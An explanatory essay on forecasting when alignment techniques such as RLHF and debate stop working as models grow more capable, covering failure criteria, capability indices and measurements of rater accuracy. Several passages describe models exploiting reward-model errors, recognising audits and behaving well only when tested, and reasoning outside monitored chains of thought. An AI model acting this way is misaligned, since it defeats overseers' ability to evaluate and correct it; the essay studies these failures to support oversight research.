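# Predicting in advance the capability level at which an alignment technique breaks

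## What it means for an alignment technique to break

An alignment technique is a method developers use to try to make an AI model behave as they intend. A common one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show people pairs of answers written by a language model and ask which is better. They use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. Then they train the language model further to write answers with high predicted ratings. In this last stage, the reward model rates the answers in place of people, who see only a small part of what the language model writes.

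The method depends on the overseer, the person or model that judges another model's outputs, and an overseer can lack what they need to judge those outputs well. For example, a homeowner rating the electrician who rewired her kitchen can see that the lights come on and the sockets are straight, but not whether the cable behind the plaster is thick enough for the oven. Even if she could see the cable, she would not know how thick it should be. Her rating is still useful because careless electricians tend to leave crooked sockets as well as bad joints. It stops being useful when she hires electricians who do the visible work perfectly regardless of how well they do the work behind the wall.

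RLHF may likewise work today because a model's bad answers tend to look bad, and stop working on a later model whose bad answers look fine. Whether a technique works therefore depends largely on the capability gap, which is how much more capable the overseen model is than its overseer on a stated scale, such as a benchmark index. A technique's breaking point is the lowest capability level, or the smallest capability gap, at which its measured performance falls below a threshold set beforehand. In symbols, the breaking point is the lowest $c$ at which $q(c) < \tau$, where $q(c)$ is the technique's measured performance on models of capability $c$ and $\tau$ is the threshold.

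When the overseer is itself a model, the capability level at which a technique breaks can change even if the gap it can bridge stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique works until the overseen model is 10 points more capable than its overseer. It then breaks at 110 if the overseers are humans who stay at 100, and at 130 if the overseer is a model at 120, provided that a 10-point gap is equally hard to bridge at higher levels, which it may not be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that larger models write outputs that are harder to criticise and also become better critics, so scale affects both sides of the gap. It also cites experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) with four oversight games. The overseer's success rate fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

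Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer reliably judge a stronger model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that show how the problem has changed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human time, whereas in 2022 Bowman and colleagues were concerned with the limited ability of humans "supervising systems that potentially outperform us". In debate, one proposed method, two models argue for and against a claim, and the judge weighs their arguments without having to do the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two other methods and concludes that it is too early to rank them for AI agents in real use. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading developer using such a protocol in production. Forecasts about debate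 therefore concern an experimental method, whereas developers already use RLHF to train their products.

### Three ways of breaking

An alignment technique can break when the overseer's signal becomes wrong. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out in its account of RLHF that raters may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. Training then steers the model away from such answers. The opposite error seems worse for safety. Raters mark up an answer that is wrong but well written, and training produces more like it. Collecting more ratings only partly helps, because averaging removes the raters' independent mistakes but not the many they share when they have the same gap in their knowledge.

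Hiring experts only postpones this problem, because once a model surpasses people across several fields, no single expert can verify its work from end to end. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tries to get around this by dividing the checking among specialists. The signal can also fail when the overseer is at least as skilled as the model, because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out, an agent can act faster than a person can review what it did. A reviewer who needs an afternoon to judge a piece of work correctly may have only two minutes, and approve it without checking it properly.

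A technique can also break when the raters do nothing wrong, because optimisation exploits errors in the reward model. The reward model assigns a score to any string of text, but only a tiny fraction of possible strings mean anything to a human reader, and raters have seen only a small part of that fraction. For other strings, the predicted ratings are guesses, and some are far too high. If developers train the language model against the reward model for long enough, it will produce nonsense that scores well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the usual remedy, a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from what they were before this training, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty keeps the model near the region where the ratings are meaningful, but it does not correct the reward model's errors, so developers still have to measure how far they can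 safely optimise. A more capable model will presumably find errors that a weaker one misses, and the text that exploits them need not look like nonsense.

In other cases a model gains an ability that developers assumed it lacked when they designed the technique. Auditing a model by watching what it does in test situations shows how it behaves elsewhere only if the model cannot tell a test from ordinary use. Monitoring the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, relies on the model being unable to do the dangerous part of its reasoning without writing it down. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects the dominant forms of alignment auditing to degrade further in the next models, and models to become more aware of being in a test or in training. He gives "a successor to CoT monitors" as an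 example of a milestone that developers should have to reach before they go past an agreed limit.

Failures of this sort are hard to forecast because the metric that developers watch may not fall. If an electrician can work out which jobs a building inspector will visit, the pass rate goes up, but the inspector learns much less about the electrician's work. Similarly, a model that recognises audits may still behave well outside them, but a clean audit no longer distinguishes a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in audits. It therefore makes sense to track the model's ability to recognise audits.

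The type of failure being forecast matters because each type needs a very different repair. If overseers misjudge outputs, the developer needs overseers with more knowledge, more time or better help. If training exploits errors in the reward model, the developer can stop optimising earlier or collect fresh ratings on the outputs that the model has drifted towards. If the technique's founding assumption has become false, the technique probably needs replacing. The failures also make each other worse. For example, a reward model trained on confused raters' judgements has more errors for optimisation to exploit.

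### Why developers want the estimate early

Developers ordinarily learn where an alignment technique fails by using it until it does. Someone notices the failure and works out the cause, then the developers change the technique and train and test again. How well this works depends on how much time they have before the next, more capable model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that the company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Developers who must find and fix a failure between two such releases have two to three months. They may have less, since the technique is applied during training, well before the public sees the model.

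The rounds may also be getting more consequential. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to the developer Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that capabilities there were advancing very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the confidence interval at about 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders cannot check the figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

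Ramez Naam disputes the fast reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of real task AI can handle is shorter and grows more slowly than the popular charts imply. He is probably right that benchmark trends overstate what models can do. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still reports a substantial change in its internal data. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On either reading, a technique could have to work on a noticeably more capable model within the year.

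### Forecasting a failure and detecting one

Developers can detect a failure by testing a finished model, or try to forecast it before they train the model. A forecast can draw only on weaker models and a guess about how capable the new one will be. Where a test works, it is better evidence because it involves no extrapolation. But by the time developers can run it, they have already used their computing budget, and if the technique failed, the failure is already in the model.

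Testing also reduces the time left for repair. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks. The evaluators first find a set-up in which the model performs properly, then launch six runs of every task, about a thousand in all, restart the ones that break, and have several people review the runs that look like cheating. This places the model on one capability scale, but testing whether an alignment technique still works on it requires a separate experiment. Since May 2026, METR has also marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*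 that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Forecasts, by contrast, can be made as early as one likes, but they assume that the next model will resemble the previous ones in the respects that matter. Pachocki's essay describes how OpenAI tracks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8, the range in which OpenAI saw striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A company can plan for the next value on this curve, but Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would come with which value, and that he does not know what abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Forecasting a breaking point therefore requires measurements of the technique itself at several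 capability levels, in addition to a forecast of general capability. If the technique assumes that the model lacks an ability, that ability must be measured too.

Forecasters also do well to separate the capability level at which a technique breaks from the date when a model reaches that level, because forecasts of dates are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses one forecaster's median guess that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after its predecessor with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, already half the year-end figure with most of the year left. The forecaster does not take the 12 hours literally, since few of the long tasks have measured human times. An error like this would undermine a prediction that a technique will work until next summer, but not an estimate of the capability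 level at which it fails.

### The order of the work

Predicting when a technique will break first requires a definition of failure. For example, a developer that uses RLHF on medical questions, with raters who have no medical training, might say the technique has failed if raters prefer the answer that specialists judge correct in fewer than 75% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The developer has to set this threshold before seeing any results, because afterwards it could easily find a reason to accept a slightly lower one.

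The developer next chooses a measurement. Here, the same raters could judge answers from four existing models of rising capability, evenly spaced on the chosen scale, while specialists check the raters' choices. The developer then fits a curve to the results from the three weakest models and tests it on the fourth. Suppose the raters' accuracy is 91%, 88% and 85% on the first three. A straight line predicts 82% for the fourth model and reaches 75% a little beyond the sixth step of the scale. But the fourth result, which the developer had set aside, is 78%. Accuracy is falling faster than the line predicted, and the technique may not last beyond the fifth step. Without this check, the developer would have relied on RLHF for a step or more too long. The check is called a backtest because the developer forecasts the result for an existing model from weaker models only, then compares the forecast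 with the measurement.

Last, the developer sets a margin by stopping its reliance on the technique at a capability level below the estimated breaking point. Part of the margin covers the error found in the backtest. The rest has to cover failures that would not show up in the raters' scores, and the developer must judge how large to make it because it can't be estimated from the fitted curve.

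## Choosing the failure criterion and the capability scale

The claim that RLHF will stop working on much more capable models cannot prove false. Whatever happens, the person who made it can reply that the models are not capable enough yet, or that the raters were careless. A forecast that can fail has to name the technique, the tasks, the score, the threshold, the overseer and the capability scale, which is the number used to rank models. For the developer who applies RLHF to medical questions, it might run like this:

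> RLHF with lay raters will break on medical questions between 176 and 184 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The raters will have five minutes per pair of answers and no outside help. On a fixed set of 500 pairs, they will prefer the answer that specialists judge correct at least 75% of the time for models below that range, and less often for models above it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' scores on many benchmarks. The forecast is wrong if raters score only 70% on a model with an ECI of 170, or still score 80% on a model at 190. If the forecast didn't specify that raters get five minutes, the forecaster could say afterwards that they should have had ten. The number of pairs also matters because, with 500 pairs, chance alone can move the measured score almost four points above or below a true score of 75%. A result of 73% would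 therefore not show clearly whether the true score is below 75%.

The threshold should depend on what the score is for. If the ratings are for training, a developer could add deliberate mistakes to the ratings used to train a small model and find the share of wrong ratings at which training stops improving its answers. That share may differ for a larger model, but measuring it is still better than picking a round number such as 75%.

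### Three shapes of failure

A fixed threshold suits a score that declines, as the raters' accuracy does in the medical example, but a score can also level off. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a player's skill at an oversight game as flat until the player has some minimum of general capability, then rising linearly, then flat again when further capability brings no benefit. The upper plateau is harmless in a game like noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw, but it is a failure if the overseer's accuracy stays at 85% while the models it judges keep getting better at hard tasks, because the technique no longer turns extra capability into better oversight. Accuracy that stays at 85% never falls below a 75% threshold, so the forecaster needs another criterion, such as accuracy rising by less than one percentage point over the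 next ten points of ECI.

The score can also fall to the deference baseline, which is the accuracy an overseer would reach by accepting every answer the model gives, and so equals the model's own accuracy. Suppose three successive models give right answers 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and reviewers correctly accept or reject 84%, 86% and 87% of those answers. The reviewers improve, but their advantage over accepting everything goes from 14 points to 6 to minus 3. Oversight adds nothing once $q(c) \le a(c)$, where $q(c)$ is now the overseer's accuracy and $a(c)$ is the share of the model's answers that are right. The forecaster fixes this rule in advance, even though the value of $a(c)$ changes from model to model.

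Accuracy is a poor score for this comparison when a few errors matter far more than the rest. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, accepting every answer gives 990 correct verdicts. A reviewer who catches 5 of the wrong answers but also rejects 20 right ones gives only 975, below the baseline. Yet if each wrong answer could poison a patient, her review is still well worth having. In such cases the criterion should be the share of dangerous errors caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

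When the overseer chooses between two answers, there is no single answer to accept, so deferring means asking the model which one is correct and accepting its reply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges which of two statements was true, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Whether they beat the deference baseline depends on how often Opus 4.5 picks the true statement when asked directly. If it does so 90% of the time, asking it is more accurate than judging the debate, provided it answers honestly, which the developer cannot take for granted.

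### The candidate scales

Parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to set them, describe how developers built a model, not what it can do. Developers know both before training starts, so these are the only scales on which the next model's position needs no forecast. Unfortunately, models with the same parameter count or training compute become more capable every year. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scores 131, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion, released about a year later, scores 142. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Compute figures are also scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Neither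 scale has a maximum, but both work best for comparing models that one developer trained in the same way at about the same time.

Chatbot Arena has people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Engels and colleagues use these ratings to measure general capability, but they call them imperfect and suspect that some of the scatter among their weaker models reflects what people like rather than intelligence. The ratings are a bigger problem for a forecast about RLHF, because they depend on the same kind of human judgement whose failure the forecaster wants to predict. If voters cannot tell a brilliant proof from a plausible one, a model gains no rating for writing brilliant proofs. The scale therefore flattens at about the point where RLHF breaks,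 so the capability gap between the model and its raters looks small and the raters appear to be coping well.

Accuracy on the task itself is the most direct scale, and it gives the deference baseline without extra measurement. It stops distinguishing between models when their accuracy is near 100%, and it doesn't measure capability on other tasks. Predicting whether the technique will break on the next model also requires a forecast of that model's accuracy.

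The ECI is an attempt to get round this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which compares students who sat different exams. In the simplest form of the model, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The fit estimates all of these together. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

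The index has no maximum, but the benchmarks it is built from do, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the time before a single benchmark saturates at one to three years. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to show how saturation makes the index less precise. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, fixes an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. The author warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but the reason behind them is sound. Near the top of the logistic curve, a large difference in capability makes a small difference in score. Without new and harder benchmarks, the index becomes least precise for the most capable models, which are the ones a forecast of a breaking point is about.

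ECI values also change when Epoch AI refits the model, even for systems with no new data, and in November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A forecaster should therefore save the edition of the index or give the score relative to a named model, such as "12 points above GPT-5.5 Pro".

A point may also not represent the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection doesn't affect a forecast that a technique breaks at 180, since checking it only requires knowing which models are above 180. It does matter for a forecast about a gap, which assumes that 12 points represent the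 same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

METR's time horizon has more natural units. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the time each task takes a human expert. Horizons grow exponentially, so it makes sense to measure gaps in doublings rather than hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling. If that still holds, a gap of 12 points is 2.4 doublings, or a horizon about five times as long.

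But the scale is hard to use at the frontier because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Five times 16 hours is 80 hours, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts only 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer in a suite of 228, so nobody could confirm on this scale that a model had reached the breaking point. Lower measurements are also uncertain because the human times are estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this noise might cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, or half a doubling, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

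For most forecasts, the ECI seems the best choice for ranking models, with accuracy on the task measured alongside it. The task time horizon is a useful check below 16 hours.

### When a general scale misleads about one domain

A model can be much better or worse at the task being forecast than its general score implies. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times lower, partly because models perceive screens poorly. For an agent that clicks through a hospital's booking system, a forecast based on software tasks would predict oversight failure far too early.

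A general capability index can also err in the dangerous direction, by understating the capability that matters for the technique. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models have scored above their general ECI in software engineering across most generations. The gap between Claude and the reviewers of its code is therefore larger than the general index suggests, and review may fail while the developer still thinks there is a safety margin.

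The choice of capability scale can change even the sign of the gap between debater and judge. Carro and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as the debater because leaderboards placed it above all their AI judges, a measure they acknowledge is limited. In Epoch AI's table, though, Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 150.0 and GPT-5.2, one of the supposedly weaker judges, has 153.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and Epoch AI may have run the models at different settings. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy clearly rose, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4, which is almost 8 points below the debater on the ECI, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. GPT-5.2's gain would count as a success of weak oversight on the leaderboard scale, but on the ECI it comes from a stronger model judging a weaker one, so it is little evidence of where oversight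 by a weaker model fails.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a partial remedy by calculating separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity from benchmarks in each field. There is no index for medicine, so a forecaster in that field has to run the models on medical questions and check whether they rank in the same order as on the ECI. Good benchmark results also don't guarantee good work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

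### Absolute level or gap

A forecaster can state the breaking point as a level ("ECI 180") or as a gap ("12 points above the overseer"). The two forecasts are equivalent only while the overseer's level stays fixed. If an AI overseer gains 10 points a year and the frontier gains 14, the gap widens by 4 points a year. If they start at the same level, a technique that fails at a 12-point gap lasts three years. If both gain 14 points a year, the gap never widens. A person who checks work with the help of an AI assistant also counts as an improving overseer, because the assistant improves.

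Many developers would want the overseer to be an older model that they have had time to examine. The capability gap then equals the overseer's age multiplied by the rate of frontier progress. If the frontier advances 14 points a year and the gap can be at most 12 points, the overseer can be at most about ten months behind. If progress sped up to 28 points a year, the maximum lag would drop to about five months, so a procedure that had worked for years could fail without anyone changing it.

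In Engels and colleagues' framework, oversight across a 12-point gap in general capability is equally hard at every level only if the overseer's skill and the overseen model's skill rise equally fast with general capability. In their experiments, they did not. In debate, the judges' skill rose while the debaters' stayed flat, so oversight across a fixed gap gets easier as both sides improve. In a game where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it, the hider's skill rose faster, so oversight gets harder. A forecast stated as a gap should therefore also give the range of capability levels over which the gap was measured.

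### From a level to a date

Suppose a technique fails at a gap of 12 ECI points, and its overseers are people who are level with today's best model and do not improve. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that set a new record on release, and finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gave an earlier estimate of about 15 points a year since April 2024. At a rate of $r$ points a year, a gap of $g$ points takes $12g/r$ months to open, so a 12-point gap takes about ten months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's line is at 168.3 on 19 November 2026, so the technique would fail at 180.3, in late September 2027.

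| Trend of the frontier | ECI points a year | Months until the gap is 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 24 |
| All frontier models before April 2024 | 8 | 18 |
| Since September 2024 | 14 | 10.3 |
| Since April 2024, earlier estimate | 15 | 9.6 |
| Twice the current rate | 28 | 5.1 |

The two slow rates come from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became dominant at the frontier. Progress would probably return to those rates only if the gains from training models to reason this way ran out. The fast rate is hypothetical for the ECI, but it is roughly what would follow if the doubling that METR's visiting researchers estimated inside Anthropic spread to the whole frontier. METR's horizons also began growing faster in late 2024, but this may not be independent support for the current rate. *General capability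 and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, which could distort both measures in the same way.

Even if the trend holds, the frontier moves in jumps. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro had seven weeks earlier, which is nearly three months of growth at the trend rate. Claude Fable 5 then added less than a point in June, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by mid-August. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on 19 November runs from 164.7 to 174.4, and a model at the top of that range would already have covered half of the 12 points.

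The starting gap is at least as uncertain as the speed, because the ECI has no entry for humans. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with human baselines and splits capability into four kinds. On agentic tasks, the best models matched a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, human experts were still ahead. If the trend is linear, models will pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028, though four of the ten runs of the analysis moved such dates by months or years. An overseer who starts 5 points behind the model has 7 points left, or six months at the current rate, while one who starts 5 points ahead has 17 points left, or more than fourteen months.

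## Measuring when human raters stop giving a usable signal

In the medical example, the developer tests the lay raters against specialists' verdicts on several models' answers. The raters don't see these verdicts. They approve or reject answers one at a time, with as much time as in ordinary work. The developer then measures the fraction of right answers they approve, $t$, and the fraction of wrong answers they approve, $f$, and plots both against the model's capability. Raters give a usable signal while $t$ stays well above $f$.

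The developer should also sort the questions by difficulty, for example by how long a specialist needs for each. Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. If 40% of a weak model's errors are on easy questions, its overall $f$ is 44%. If a stronger model makes only 10% of its errors on easy questions, its $f$ is 56%. Raters miss a larger share of the stronger model's errors because those errors are more often on hard questions, not because they are more convincing. Raters who know more medicine would help, but training raters to resist persuasive writing would not.

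Fresh, attentive raters will probably do better than the people whose ratings a developer uses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one agent action after another stop paying close attention. It also reviews evidence that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for oversight. Measured $f$ may therefore be lower in a twenty-minute session than in the fifth hour of a shift.

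The method also needs an answer key, and on some questions experts do not agree on one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained their ratings by a coherent clinical philosophy, so more careful rating would not have made them agree. When no answer counts as right, $t$ and $f$ are undefined.

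A majority verdict can depend on who is on the panel. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing ratings, which reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Among other checks, they recommend showing people the same item again in a later session. A developer could do this with the specialists who write the answer key, and drop the questions on which they contradict themselves.

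### The point at which approval stops helping

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right. If an approved answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is

$$R = pt + (1-p)f, \qquad \frac{dR}{dp} = t - f.$$

Training therefore pushes the model towards right answers in proportion to $t-f$. When $t=f$, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If $f$ exceeds $t$, wrong answers earn more, and training makes the model less accurate.

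Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$. Raters approve 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the approved answers are right. If $f$ rises to 0.6, they approve 24 wrong answers, and the share falls to 69%. At $f=0.9$ it is 60%, the same as among all 100 answers. This share is a poor measure for strong models, because if 98% of a model's answers are right, then 98% of the approved ones are right even when $t=f$ and the ratings carry no information.

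RLHF usually asks raters to choose between two answers. Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong, and that a rater judges each separately, prefers an approved answer to a rejected one, and tosses a coin if both get the same verdict. The chance of choosing the right answer is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}.$$

The 75% threshold in the medical forecast corresponds to $t-f=0.5$, for example $t=0.9$ and $f=0.4$. A developer has good reason to set the threshold well above the point where $t=f$, because the number of ratings needed to see which answer raters favour is roughly proportional to $1/(t-f)^2$. If $t-f$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the developer needs about 36 times as many ratings. This assumes the raters' mistakes are independent, which they often are not.

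Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested raters who were close to this limit. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, to judge answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them to solve. Each rater judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Because half the answers were wrong, we can calculate $f$ from the reported accuracy and the reported approval rate for right answers.

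| What raters saw with the answer | $t$ | $f$ | $t-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Full reasoning trace | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

With the answer alone, $t-f$ was within about one standard error of zero. The full reasoning trace raised approval of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and gave the same $t-f$ as arguments for and against the answer. These figures do not fit well with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments help them tell right from wrong. The two-sided arguments may still be preferable where approving a wrong answer is the worse mistake, because they gave the lowest $f$. But with fewer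 than 100 right and 100 wrong answers judged per condition, the study is too small to rank these aids with confidence.

### Why better models are harder to measure

Measuring $f$ requires wrong answers, and better models give fewer of them. With $n$ wrong answers, the standard error of $f$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$. A model that errs 40% of the time makes about 400 errors in 1,000 answers. If $f$ is 0.3, its standard error is then about 0.02. At an error rate of 2%, the same 1,000 answers contain about 20 errors, and the standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 230 errors, which means rating nearly 12,000 answers. At five minutes each, that is almost 1,000 hours.

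Using more raters doesn't make up for testing them on too few errors. If ten people judge the same 20 errors, the developer has 200 judgements but still knows only how well raters spot those 20 errors, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot.

Where a computer can check answers against the answer key, the developer can save most of the raters' time. The model answers 12,000 questions, the computer picks out the wrong answers, about 240 of them, and raters see those mixed with 240 right ones. This takes 40 hours of rating instead of 1,000. But raters probably look harder when half the answers are wrong than when one in fifty is, so the measured $f$ may be too low. The developer can check this by giving another group of raters a mixture with far fewer errors and seeing whether $f$ rises.

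The training signal also weakens as errors become rare. If $\theta$ is the model's log-odds of answering correctly, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(t-f).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when 60% of answers are right and about 0.02 when 98% are, so the push towards correctness is about twelve times weaker for the same $t$ and $f$. Most of the remaining differences in approval are between two right answers, so they probably reflect tone, length or layout.

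### Planting errors

A developer who has too few natural errors can create some by editing correct answers. OpenAI did this in an early study of models that review code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. OpenAI also asked them to check that a reviewing model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

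In OpenAI's study, planted errors were harder for people to catch than natural ones, and more severe on average. But a rater had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, so the set left out the bugs that raters had missed. The study therefore doesn't show whether planted errors are easier or harder to catch than natural errors as a whole. Planted errors could be easier to spot because an edit may clash with the text around it. The edits were detectable to some degree, since when McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited programs from untouched ones, small models struggled but larger ones did steadily better.

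The measured $f$ also depends on the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones, which gives $t=0.90$ and $f=0.56$. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A developer could have reported an $f$ anywhere between 0.45 and 0.71 by choosing which errors to plant.

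To choose planted errors fairly, the developer can have specialists grade a sample of natural errors by severity, then plant errors with the same mix of severities. The developer can also check the method on an older, weaker model, which makes enough natural errors to measure $f$ on both planted and natural errors. If raters approve 30% of that model's planted errors and 45% of its natural ones, planted errors probably make raters look more reliable than they are on newer models too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

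*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) already provides some of this material. It contains long worked solutions in medicine, surgery, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts marked the solutions as right or flawed and recorded the error in most of the flawed ones. The medical set has 222 solutions that the experts judged reliable enough to use. A model wrote them in answer to questions chosen to elicit mistakes, so their errors are natural. The science set has 382 solutions, and experts wrote the flawed ones. A developer could give the same raters solutions with both natural and expert-written errors.

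Recchia and colleagues also use the notes on each error to check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. If raters reject 10% of right answers out of vague suspicion, they presumably reject some wrong ones for the same reason. Those rejections of wrong answers lower $f$ without showing that the raters can find errors, and they may become rarer or stop once the writing is more polished. So far the researchers have tested AI judges on the collection, not lay raters. The flawed solutions come from experts and older models, so raters may find a newer model's mistakes harder to catch.

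### Raters with a model's help

OpenAI first tried to improve its raters' judgement by having a model point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave labellers a model's criticisms of written answers. The labellers found more flaws at every level of severity, although most of the extra ones were minor, and took little more time overall. Most of the criticisms they submitted used one of the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of those further. They also gave the answers lower ratings, but this alone does not show a better signal, because $t$ may have fallen along with $f$.

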